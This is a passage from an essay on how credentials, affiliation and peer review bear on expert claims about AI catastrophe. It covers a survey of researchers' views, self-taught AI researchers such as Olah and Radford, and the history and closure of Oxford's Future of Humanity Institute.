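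The least concerned respondents in Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among people who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

That conclusion goes well beyond his data. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). The group that knew the idea well contained only about 23 people. With such a low response rate, people who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

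Even a strong correlation would not show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who consider the worry silly. The small group of safety researchers knew the terms and was far more worried than everyone else, so it may have produced much of the correlation. Knowing a field's vocabulary also doesn't show that the field is right, since people who can explain a horoscope in detail are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology.

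Sceptics could also reverse Field's reasoning and claim that fear of AI comes from not understanding it, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning. That claim would rest on the same kind of weak evidence as Field's explanation.

Field's survey included a more direct test of his explanation. He gave each person one of four short texts at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. If people are sceptical mainly because they have not heard the arguments, those who read the warnings should have become more worried. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but too little to rule out chance. One short text may not be enough to change people's minds, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Still, the result does not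 support the idea that scepticism would disappear if researchers read the arguments.

Many respondents may have known the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. Most (77%) also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field's results do support Yampolskiy's narrower point that someone can be an accomplished AI researcher and know little about AI safety, so a listener shouldn't assume that someone who has published at NeurIPS has studied the case for catastrophe.

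### Who owns the question?

All these charges assume somebody has the right to say where a field ends. The economist and blogger Noah Smith objects to this assumption in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* Ballantyne says the biologist Richard Dawkins appears to trespass on the philosophy of religion. Smith replies that Dawkins has written mainly about religion for at least a decade, and asks why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists.

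Smith points out that communities of experts mostly decide for themselves who counts as an expert. This works well in chemistry, where real experts can produce useful results and cranks cannot. Elsewhere, members of a group can occupy a subject by praising and citing each other without earning any authority over it. He calls this epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists, who for years promised tests that never came, and a school of economists who won Nobel Prizes for models that barely resembled the real economy.

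Smith's objection is a good reply to anyone who says that only machine-learning departments are qualified to discuss AI catastrophe. By Yudkowsky's account, hardly anybody was working on how to give advanced AI safe goals before 2015, so there was almost no existing field for him to trespass on. But the objection applies equally to AI safety researchers and the rationalist community, whose members also read, praise and recommend each other. Neither they nor the machine-learning departments can demonstrate expertise on extinction the way a chemist can demonstrate a reaction.

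Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. In one study, researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups than for its own. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued against official advice on masks, and health authorities later accepted that she had been right. Smith acknowledges that many other outsiders spread dangerous nonsense about the virus, and he does not try to measure how common each kind of outsider is.

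A novel idea can also be wrong, as Pauling's theory about vitamin C was. Outsiders are most useful when somebody can easily check their ideas. Watson describes a website on which the drug company Eli Lilly posted 21 problems that its chemists could not solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer who specialised in chemical patents, solved just over a third of them. The company lost little by listening to everyone because it could test each suggestion and reject the bad ones, but nobody can test a theory of human extinction in this way.

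When no such test exists, people can at least ask experts from the other fields to look for mistakes. The 2024 paper in *Science* by Bengio and colleagues, which warned of extreme risks from AI, had the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among its authors. That team had far more of the relevant expertise than Bengio had alone. But people who reject a warning rarely help write it, so even a team this varied lacks the people most likely to find the warning's errors.

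## Researchers without degrees in machine learning

Machine learning suits self-taught people better than most sciences do, because anyone with a computer can test many of its ideas. Several leading AI researchers never earned a doctorate in the subject, and people sometimes cite them as proof that degrees don't matter. These examples tend to mix college dropouts with people who left a doctorate early and people with doctorates in physics. Their scientific training may range from one year for a dropout to ten for a physicist.

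### No degree at all

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has no degree. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, he explains that he left university to support an acquaintance who was on trial in Toronto and was acquitted of all charges. In 2012 Olah received a Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people to pursue their own projects, and he never returned to university.

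Olah works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Engineers train these networks without writing out the steps for recognising a face or translating a sentence, so even they don't know what those steps are. Olah helped develop feature visualization, which generates images showing what each part of a network responds to. Other researchers can test his findings. If he reports that one part of a network detects curves, they can show it curves and straight lines and see which activate it. Many researchers have built on these methods. Olah worked at Google and OpenAI before helping to start Anthropic.

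The fellowship soon gave Olah a credential, since a committee awards it to a few young people, even if its purpose is to keep them out of university. Olah says the $100,000 mattered less than the approval that came with it, because adults who had not supported his plans "totally came around".

Alec Radford's research led to ChatGPT, and he has no degree either. *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot* (Pressman, 2023) describes how Radford and a friend, Slater Victoroff, worked on deep learning in a dormitory at a small engineering college near Boston. They competed on Kaggle, a website that hosts contests to write the best predictive software, and their success attracted paying customers. In 2014 Radford dropped out to work on their company, Indico.

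At Indico, Radford and Luke Metz developed DCGAN, a neural network that learns from a collection of images and then creates new ones. Soumith Chintala, a member of LeCun's team, advised them and helped them publish the work. In April 2016 Nvidia's chief executive demonstrated the technology at a major event and credited it to LeCun's laboratory, though Chintala has said ever since that Indico did most of the work. The audience could see that the network worked, but the famous laboratory still got the credit. Victoroff says this was a big reason Radford left for OpenAI, though one of Indico's investors thinks Radford simply needed more computing power than a small company could afford.

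At OpenAI, Radford was the lead author of the 2018 paper behind the first GPT model. The model learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, and researchers then adapted it to particular tasks using much less data. Rivals could check the results by running the same language tests. Within months, a Google team built a model called BERT, made the same size as Radford's for comparison, and beat his scores. In 2019 OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* linked to a paper and code for the next version, GPT-2, although the company held back the largest model at first.

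Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, credits Radford with the initial breakthrough behind ChatGPT and says the company let Radford do whatever he wanted. Radford's missing degree may not have bothered Brockman, who dropped out of college in 2010, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Olah and Radford both learned partly from other people, and got much of what a doctoral student gets without earning a doctorate. Radford spent about three years at college and compared his job at OpenAI to joining a graduate program. Olah thinks the best way to learn technique is to write code alongside someone who already has it. He suggests learning which problems are worth working on by listing some and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten.

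### No doctorate

Someone who leaves a doctorate early has much more academic training than someone who is entirely self-taught. 80,000 Hours also interviewed Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, and Catherine Olsson, who left a doctorate in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain. Ziegler prepared for about six weeks before OpenAI hired him, whereas his doctorate might have taken six years.

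Ziegler was lead author on a 2019 paper about training language models with human preferences. People chose the best of several pieces of text, and the model learned to write more like their choices. OpenAI published the code and later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT. Olsson went on to Anthropic, where she was lead author on a 2022 paper about parts of language models that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. Her team could switch these parts off in small models to see how much worse the models became.

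Ziegler and Olsson show that people can do important AI research without finishing a doctorate. But Ziegler already had the background to get into Stanford before his six weeks of study, so his story is little help in judging someone who has never studied a technical subject.

### A degree in another subject

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, surveyed its technical staff when it had only 24 of them. Twelve had doctorates, of which nine were in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. None was in machine learning, though the company hired two people with such doctorates soon afterwards. Computer science was the most common degree among the other twelve. One person, apparently the only one without a degree, had a GED, a certificate that Americans can earn instead of finishing high school.

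A degree in another subject may be what a project needs. In *About me*, Sam Greydanus lists a physics major at Dartmouth College and research at Google Brain. One of his projects combined neural networks with Hamiltonian mechanics, a way of describing motion that keeps track of a system's total energy. His physics training probably gave him an advantage over most computer scientists on this project. Anyone can check whether the resulting network predicts a pendulum's swing better than an ordinary network does.

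Steven Byrnes worked as a physicist at Draper, a research laboratory in the Boston area, from 2015 to 2021. He now studies how to make AI with general abilities safe, mostly by thinking about neuroscience and algorithms. His work is harder to check than Greydanus's because nobody can yet build a brain-like AI to test any claim he makes about what it would want. His years in physics show that he can master a difficult mathematical subject, but readers have to judge his arguments about AI themselves or ask people who know both AI and neuroscience.

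Other backgrounds are further from machine learning. Jack Clark, who signed the Cambridge warning in September, studied literature, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code*. Clark has learned a lot about AI by helping to run a company that builds it, but his degree adds no authority to the warning.

### What AI companies ask for

Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned it. According to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience, about half have doctorates, and "plenty" of colleagues never went to college. The company advises applicants to put independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés.

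Those figures make doctorates look less important than they are. Only about 2% of American adults have one. If a company hired from that population and half its staff had doctorates, someone with a doctorate would be about 50 times as likely to work there as someone without one. This doesn't mean that recruiters favour doctorates, since people who have them are also much more likely to apply. But a listener who knows only that someone has no doctorate shouldn't assume they are as likely to be an expert as someone with one.

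Requirements also vary by job. In a 2024 advertisement, Anthropic told candidates that they did not need formal education credentials. In another, for a job developing language models, it listed a master's degree or doctorate in computer science, machine learning or a related field among the qualifications.

Anthropic asks for academic credentials when it needs people to work on questions that are hard to settle. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* listing advertises four months of work on questions in fields such as philosophy, economics and law that have "no single checkable answer". Applicants need a finished or nearly finished doctorate in a relevant field, or equivalent research experience. This is partly because the fellowship is meant to bring in experts from those fields. It also makes sense because philosophers have no equivalent of the hour-long live coding test in which programmers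 can demonstrate their skill. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe is more like philosophy than programming.

It may also be getting harder to start out as Radford did. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular area. This change may not help people without degrees, because judgement is much harder to show a recruiter than working code.

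In autumn 2026, Anthropic advertised a research residency of up to six months that trains people to work on AI safety and requires no background in machine learning. But the company wants professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and very senior engineers. A university or an employer has already vouched for the judgement of most of these people.

Others in the industry encourage students to skip university. Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* reports that Noam Brown said on a podcast in November 2026 that promising students should leave now and join AI laboratories. Brown, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, says he has hired people who left before their final year and did exceptionally well. According to Open Magazine's *A College Alternative, a Call for AI Rules*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia are backing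 a new academy in San Francisco as an alternative to college. Miller (2026), in *Inside Silicon Valley's bet on a new path to landing a job*, describes the bet that "proof of work" can get young people into the industry.

Olah gives almost the opposite advice. Whether to go to university may be the question people email him most often, and he thinks nearly all of those who ask should go. In his view, few people have the self-discipline to work hard for years without anyone making them. As a test, he suggests asking whether the person has already completed a large project on their own initiative.

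### The people who tried and failed

Brown's experience is weak evidence about dropouts in general, because it comes from dropouts he chose to hire. Anyone who impressed OpenAI without a degree probably had some other unusual strength. Among the people a company hires, those without degrees may therefore be just as good as those with them, even if a degree is strong evidence of ability in someone the company knows nothing else about.

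Famous careers create the same problem. Kara Manke reports that John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley when he co-founded OpenAI. People expect a computer scientist to have a computer science degree, so they remember Radford's education and forget Schulman's. They also rarely hear about people who studied machine learning at home for two years and gave up.

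Suppose 1,000 people with doctorates try to become AI researchers and 200 succeed, and that 100 self-taught people also succeed. Those 100 would make a long list of inspiring exceptions, but how well a doctorate predicts success depends on how many self-taught people tried.

| Self-taught people who tried | Share of them who succeeded | How much likelier success was with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
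| 500 | 20% | No likelier |
| 5,000 | 2% | 10 times |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 times |

In every row, one successful researcher in three is self-taught and the list of exceptions is the same, so a person who knows only the list can't tell which row is true. Olah's advice suggests that the top row is wrong, since he has heard from many people considering his route and thinks most would struggle. But these people may not be typical, because the most independent people might not ask for permission.

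A doctorate could be evidence of ability even if students learned nothing while earning it. Universities choose people who already do well at difficult work, and that alone would make their graduates more likely to succeed. Whether graduates succeed because of selection or teaching matters a lot to a student deciding whether to enrol, but hardly at all to a listener deciding whom to believe.

### From working code to predictions of catastrophe

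Checking someone's work can quickly make up for a missing degree. In the middle row of the table, an unknown person with a doctorate has a 20% chance of being a good researcher, and an unknown self-taught person has a 2% chance. Suppose good researchers pass a certain test of their work 90% of the time and bad ones pass it 1% of the time.

| What the listener knows | Chance that the person with a doctorate is good | Chance that the self-taught person is good |
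|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their work | 20% | 2% |
| They passed one test | 96% | 65% |
| They passed two independent tests | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

The doctorate still matters after one test, but hardly at all after two. Olah and Radford have passed many such tests, because rivals have run their code, built on their methods and compared results. It would be silly to doubt Radford's understanding of language models because he left college early.

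No equivalent test exists for a prediction that AI will kill everyone. Anyone who makes that prediction, whether self-taught or a professor, stays in the top row unless they have done other work that a listener can check. Such work helps only as far as it requires the same abilities, so Radford's models and Hinton's research give much more reason to trust them on what training does to a neural network than on how governments would respond to a dangerous AI. Forecasts of AI progress are harder to check than code but easier to check than predictions of catastrophe, because events can confirm or refute them within a few years. This has begun to happen with the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left a doctorate in philosophy.

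Yudkowsky, who has no degree, has spent most of his career on questions that nobody can settle by running code. Some supporters compare him to Radford, but Radford's success therefore doesn't make Yudkowsky's predictions more likely to be true. It only makes it implausible that a missing degree rules out expertise in AI.

### How outsiders become recognised experts

Good work alone does not always bring recognition, as Radford found when Nvidia credited LeCun's laboratory. The sociologist Steven Epstein studied a much larger group of outsiders in "The Construction of Lay Expertise" (1995). In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists, most of whom had no scientific training, wanted faster and fairer trials of new drugs. They went to conferences, studied trial plans and learned the vocabulary of virology and statistics. By the early 1990s, some were voting members of the committees that oversaw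 the government's AIDS trials.

Epstein argues that learning the language was only part of how the activists did it. They could also speak for patients, whose agreement every trial needed. They combined moral arguments with arguments about method, and took sides in disputes researchers were already having. For example, many researchers wanted to exclude patients who took other drugs, so that the results would be easier to interpret. The activists knew that desperate patients lied about their other medicines and sometimes shared their pills, so that everyone would get at least some of the real drug. Strict rules could therefore produce worse data. Some statisticians already favoured trials closer to ordinary medical practice, and found the activists useful allies.

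Self-taught writers on AI catastrophe have also learned the technical language, and they too have allies, such as Hinton, in a dispute that divides the profession. But they have no equivalent of the patients. AI companies can train their next model without help from MIRI, and nobody can draw on experience of an AI catastrophe to tell researchers what they have missed.

The activists were still wrong about some things after they gained this standing. Many had pressed for quick approval of drugs that improved blood test results. In 1993 a large European trial, Concorde, found that giving the drug AZT early raised patients' counts of certain immune cells but did not help them live longer. Some leading activists then began asking for longer and more careful trials. They could learn from their mistake because a trial had exposed it within a few years. A mistaken belief about superintelligence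 is much less likely to be exposed in this way.

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), two other sociologists, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work with specialists in their own terms without being able to do it. They think that people acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists, and that reading papers is not enough.

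Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves, though he did no physics himself. He and one of these specialists each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other researchers in it compared the answers. Seven of the researchers could not tell which answers were his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The questions required no calculations, which he could not have done.

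A self-taught writer who has argued with AI researchers for years could reach Collins's level without ever having trained a network. Such a person might explain the researchers' disagreements very well and notice gaps in their reasoning. But if nine specialists could not pick out the sociologist from his answers, an ordinary listener has little chance of telling from an interview whether a speaker can do the work. A better test is what the speaker has made and who uses it, which takes a few minutes to find out for Radford. Even Hinton can't yet show contributory expertise on human extinction, though, because specialists don't agree on what a successful contribution would look like.

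## What the Oxford affiliation did for existential risk philosophy

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and its researchers studied human extinction there for 19 years. Ideas that had circulated on mailing lists and blogs now came from Oxford philosophers. The affiliation often exposed their arguments to scrutiny, but it also often simply helped them get a hearing.

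### From three researchers to forty

The first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. One of them, Anders Sandberg, later wrote the institute's official history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete.

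Martin's school at Oxford gave the institute about £2.5 million up to 2014. Amlin, an insurance company, paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers using the same catastrophe models might all be wrong at once. Much larger sums came after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation created by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second of which was then the largest grant in the philosophy faculty's history. At its peak the institute had around 40 staff, and Ough writes that it had outgrown the faculty that housed it.

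### Ideas between the blogs and Oxford

Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. Bostrom published his founding paper on existential risk in 2002. On its closing web page, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) identifies that paper and his 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" as predating the institute. Sandberg, less carefully, lists both ideas in his report among the concepts "originally invented at FHI".

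Ideas also went from Oxford to the internet. The institute started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong later grew out of it. Yudkowsky's essay arguing that a good argument makes its author's authority almost irrelevant first appeared on Overcoming Bias.

The institute then turned some online discussions into academic papers. Sandberg says that it "formalized" debates in the young AI safety community, and gives instrumental convergence as an example. Another example is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind. He doesn't say who began those debates, but he credits outside associates with much of the work of building new fields. Outsiders' contributions were clearer in joint papers, such as one on AI that lets people correct it, which Stuart Armstrong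 of the institute wrote in 2015 with Yudkowsky, Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI.

Some ideas circulated mostly among the same people. Bostrom suggested on Overcoming Bias that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament with delegates for each theory. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* page lists a 2021 report on this approach, which the institute published itself. A reader who met the idea on a blog and again in an Oxford report might think that two groups had reached it independently.

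### How far Oxford tested the work

Oxford helped select the institute's staff. Members of the philosophy faculty assessed Sandberg at his interview, where he explained some neuroscience and showed that he could design websites. The university later made it nearly impossible to appoint anyone without a conventional academic background, or to give a senior post to someone whose home discipline wasn't philosophy. These rules would have made it very hard for Yudkowsky, who spoke at the institute's 2008 conference, to join its staff. Sandberg complains that they kept out good people, some from under-represented groups. But they also made an Oxford post evidence of academic ability.

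The institute also screened researchers itself, offering to renew only about 30% of first contracts. Bostrom wanted people with good ideas who would take on subjects with no established method. Neither he nor the university's panels certified that a recruit's forecasts about AI were right.

Criticism came mostly from people Bostrom's institute had hired or invited. The physicist David Deutsch debated the limits of technology there, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part in its 2013 conference on AI. In 2019 the institute published work by Eric Drexler, who worked there, arguing that many specialised AI services could provide the benefits of superintelligence with little need for a system that pursues goals of its own. This challenged an assumption behind much AI safety research.

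Oxford's other philosophers seem to have contributed less. An academic from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard for" the institute. If that led them to ignore its theories instead of criticizing them, they wouldn't have found any mistakes.

Publishing made the work easier for outsiders to check. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the small team produced 40 journal papers. Its members later began publishing at AI conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. A reviewer could check its reasoning, but not whether companies would ever build the agents it described.

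This pressure to publish weakened as the institute became famous. In the early years, its researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Later, donors attached fewer conditions, and Ough reports that the staff felt less and less need to publish in traditional ways.

### What the name made easier

Politicians and officials listened to the institute without putting its theories through anything like peer review. Eight of its staff were invited to present to the UK parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, advised the UN Secretary-General's office. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in 2021. The institute may have earned some of this attention, since its biosafety team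 had recognised the danger of the coronavirus early in 2020. That is good evidence of its judgement about epidemics but much weaker evidence of its judgement about AI.

British newspapers liked the Oxford name too, and ran headlines about the fears of an "Oxford boffin". Sandberg says the institute often worried about too much publicity. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom openly acknowledged that Oxford protected his group, writing that "our unusual proclivities / are shielded from ridicule". This protection probably gave a strange but serious idea time to develop, though it would have done the same for a mistaken one.

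### A Nobel laureate's name on the title page

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether academic reviewers, who ought to be harder to impress than headline writers, are swayed by an author's prominence. It used a real finance paper by two of the study's own authors. Vernon Smith won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42.

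A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, against 28.5% when it named Inoua. To separate this effect from the reviewers' judgement of the paper, three groups received invitations with no name. One group then saw Inoua's name on the manuscript, one saw Smith's and one saw no name. The manuscripts were otherwise identical, and reviewers could not have found them online.

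| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the paper's data supported its conclusions. Huber and colleagues call this status bias. In the reviewers' defence, a Nobel laureate may be less likely to have made a mistake they had missed. But they were specialists with the whole paper in front of them, and by Yudkowsky's equation, a name should matter least in that situation.

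An experiment with one paper and one very famous economist can't show how large the effect is in other fields. Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University, so the experiment tested the effect of a personal name, not of an affiliation. Huber and colleagues kept the university the same because earlier studies had found that affiliation influences reviewers too. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 71 computer science conferences, found that newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see authors' names.

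A journal's decision to accept a paper can partly reflect the author's existing prestige. Someone who treats Bostrom's Oxford post and his publications as separate evidence may be counting some of that prestige twice, unless the journals hid his name from reviewers.

### Torres on the institute's roots

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, is one of the institute's harshest critics. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks* says Torres was a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2019 and gave talks at the Oxford institute.

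In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces this way of thinking to eugenics. The acronym is TESCREAL, which Torres coined with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. The institute's history supports part of this account. Bostrom, its founder, had belonged to a transhumanist mailing list, the institute's first major project was about the ethics of human enhancement, and he later co-wrote a paper about selecting embryos for intelligence.

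Torres also found a 1996 email to the Extropians in which Bostrom, then 23, claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom learned that the email was about to come out, so he published it himself in January 2023, called it disgusting and apologized. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

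Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Torres's account gives some reason to share this doubt, because Torres attributes the same ideological roots to people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who think it will kill everyone. If one ideology can lead to both positions, knowing that a speaker holds it doesn't help much in deciding whether their warning is true. These roots matter more for what the field counts as a catastrophe.

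### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer was working at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre, when they criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They think that studying extinction is vital but object to the "techno-utopian approach" that dominates the field. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims for as much well-being as possible, added up over everyone who will ever live. Strong longtermism often puts effects on the far future ahead of the needs of people alive today.

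Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By this definition, existential catastrophes include both a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these two outcomes in the same category. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

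Critics object that the field of existential risk is narrow. Most of it is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich people from the technology industry provide much of the money. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

Cremer and Kemp suspect that the field's values affect its advice. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommends research on making AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. They note that the field is more willing to stop dangerous biological research. One explanation they offer is that a techno-utopian future needs AI but does not need experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

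Cremer and Kemp make a good objection to Bostrom's definition, but it does little to weaken the warning about AI catastrophe. People who reject transhumanism can still object to a machine that kills most of humanity, and Cremer and Kemp accept that very different moral theories can agree on avoiding extinction. Their complaint about policy also fits the field less well now that Yudkowsky and Soares are calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

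The concern about concentrated funding is harder to dismiss, because funding can influence which arguments people develop. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, writes that some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop her and Kemp from publishing their paper, largely because they feared offending funders. She and Kemp wrote 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers. She did not know whether the fears were justified.

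Several funders told Cremer that they were not, and the philosopher William MacAskill offered to help pay for more such criticism. Another commenter thought the paper had met resistance because it was badly argued, with too many claims supported by only one or two citations. The funders' promises are welcome, but researchers who depend on a handful of donors may keep quiet even if nobody threatens them. Cremer did publish, though, and the paper lists Bostrom's institute as her employer.

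### Work that no referee has seen

David Thorstad argues that effective altruists rely too much on blog posts and reports that never went through peer review. Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad* introduces him as a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, another research group at Oxford.

A good journal keeps its reviewers' names secret so they can be honest, and its editor can reject a paper or make the author fix it. On a forum, anyone may comment after a piece is published, but the commenters often share the author's outlook and cannot block a bad piece from appearing. Thorstad says most scholars look at this work, see confident claims that AI may soon kill everyone, often from people without academic credentials, and stop reading.

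He supports his case with studies of how well reviewers judge quality. For example, among projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, those with better review scores later produced more papers and citations. This shows that reviewers can predict which work other scientists will notice. But if the reviewers knew whose proposals they were reading, some of the correlation might come from prestige, which can raise both review scores and citation counts.

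Other philosophers doubt that journals need to review papers before publishing them. Heesen and a colleague assessed the likely effects of abolishing the practice and found them to be good or neutral wherever the evidence allowed a reasonably confident judgement. Papers would still face criticism under their proposal, but only after publication.

The institute's publications are a partial answer to Thorstad, and they show that this school of thought does not exist only on blogs. The institute's researchers published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Risk Analysis*, and its 2018 paper on when AI might outperform people appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. But it issued Drexler's 2019 analysis itself, and its two most famous works, *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, were books for a wide audience.

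Journals have published its critics too. Thorstad himself wrote "High risk, low reward" for *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023. A simple version of its argument supposes that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives has value v. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r.

Removing this century's risk completely raises the total to v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk in each century. The gain is exactly v, whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 100. A higher risk now makes extinction this century more likely, but if the risk stays high, there is also less of a future to save. The gain becomes astronomical only if the risk later falls a long way, so anyone who claims an astronomical gain has to defend that assumption.

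This is a serious objection to the idea that preventing extinction outweighs everything else, and so to the strongest versions of step five. It hardly justifies complacency, since a century of human life is worth a great deal. Thorstad wants more criticism of this kind, and effective altruists are still arguing about how to get it. In May 2026, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* proposed paying specialists for reviews.

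### Why the institute closed

The institute and the university gave different accounts of why the institute closed. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, and it praised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that his email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

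Staff had long been frustrated with the university. Getting one small grant into the institute's account took 308 emails, even though Oxford had already approved it. During the pandemic, a team forecasting the spread of COVID-19 had to give up funding it had been offered to expand, partly because the team wanted to hire software engineers from outside the university.

But former members also blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. Sandberg admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics.

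Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, also told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The more conventional Global Priorities Institute was still open in the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024, which suggests the faculty objected more to how Bostrom's institute worked than to its interest in the far future. Nobody at Oxford claimed to have refuted the institute's warnings, so its closure doesn't show that they were wrong.

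### After Oxford

By late 2024 the researchers had scattered. Ord was still at Oxford, working on AI governance at the Martin School. Armstrong had co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, Drexler was still working on AI strategy, and Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Bostrom now works at his own Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

Nobody seems to have compared how reporters introduced these people, or how often officials consulted them, before and after the closure. Bostrom may have lost little, because people can still call him a former Oxford professor, but a young researcher who would have joined the institute in 2025 has no such title to use.

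The institute's AI governance team had already left the university in 2021 to escape its bureaucracy, becoming the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg, who is not a neutral source, describes it as one of the leading institutions in its field. If he is right, a group can keep its influence after giving up the Oxford name. But this team had first spent four years building its reputation at Oxford, so its success doesn't show that it could have done without the name from the start.

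## Whether credentials predict accuracy about AI

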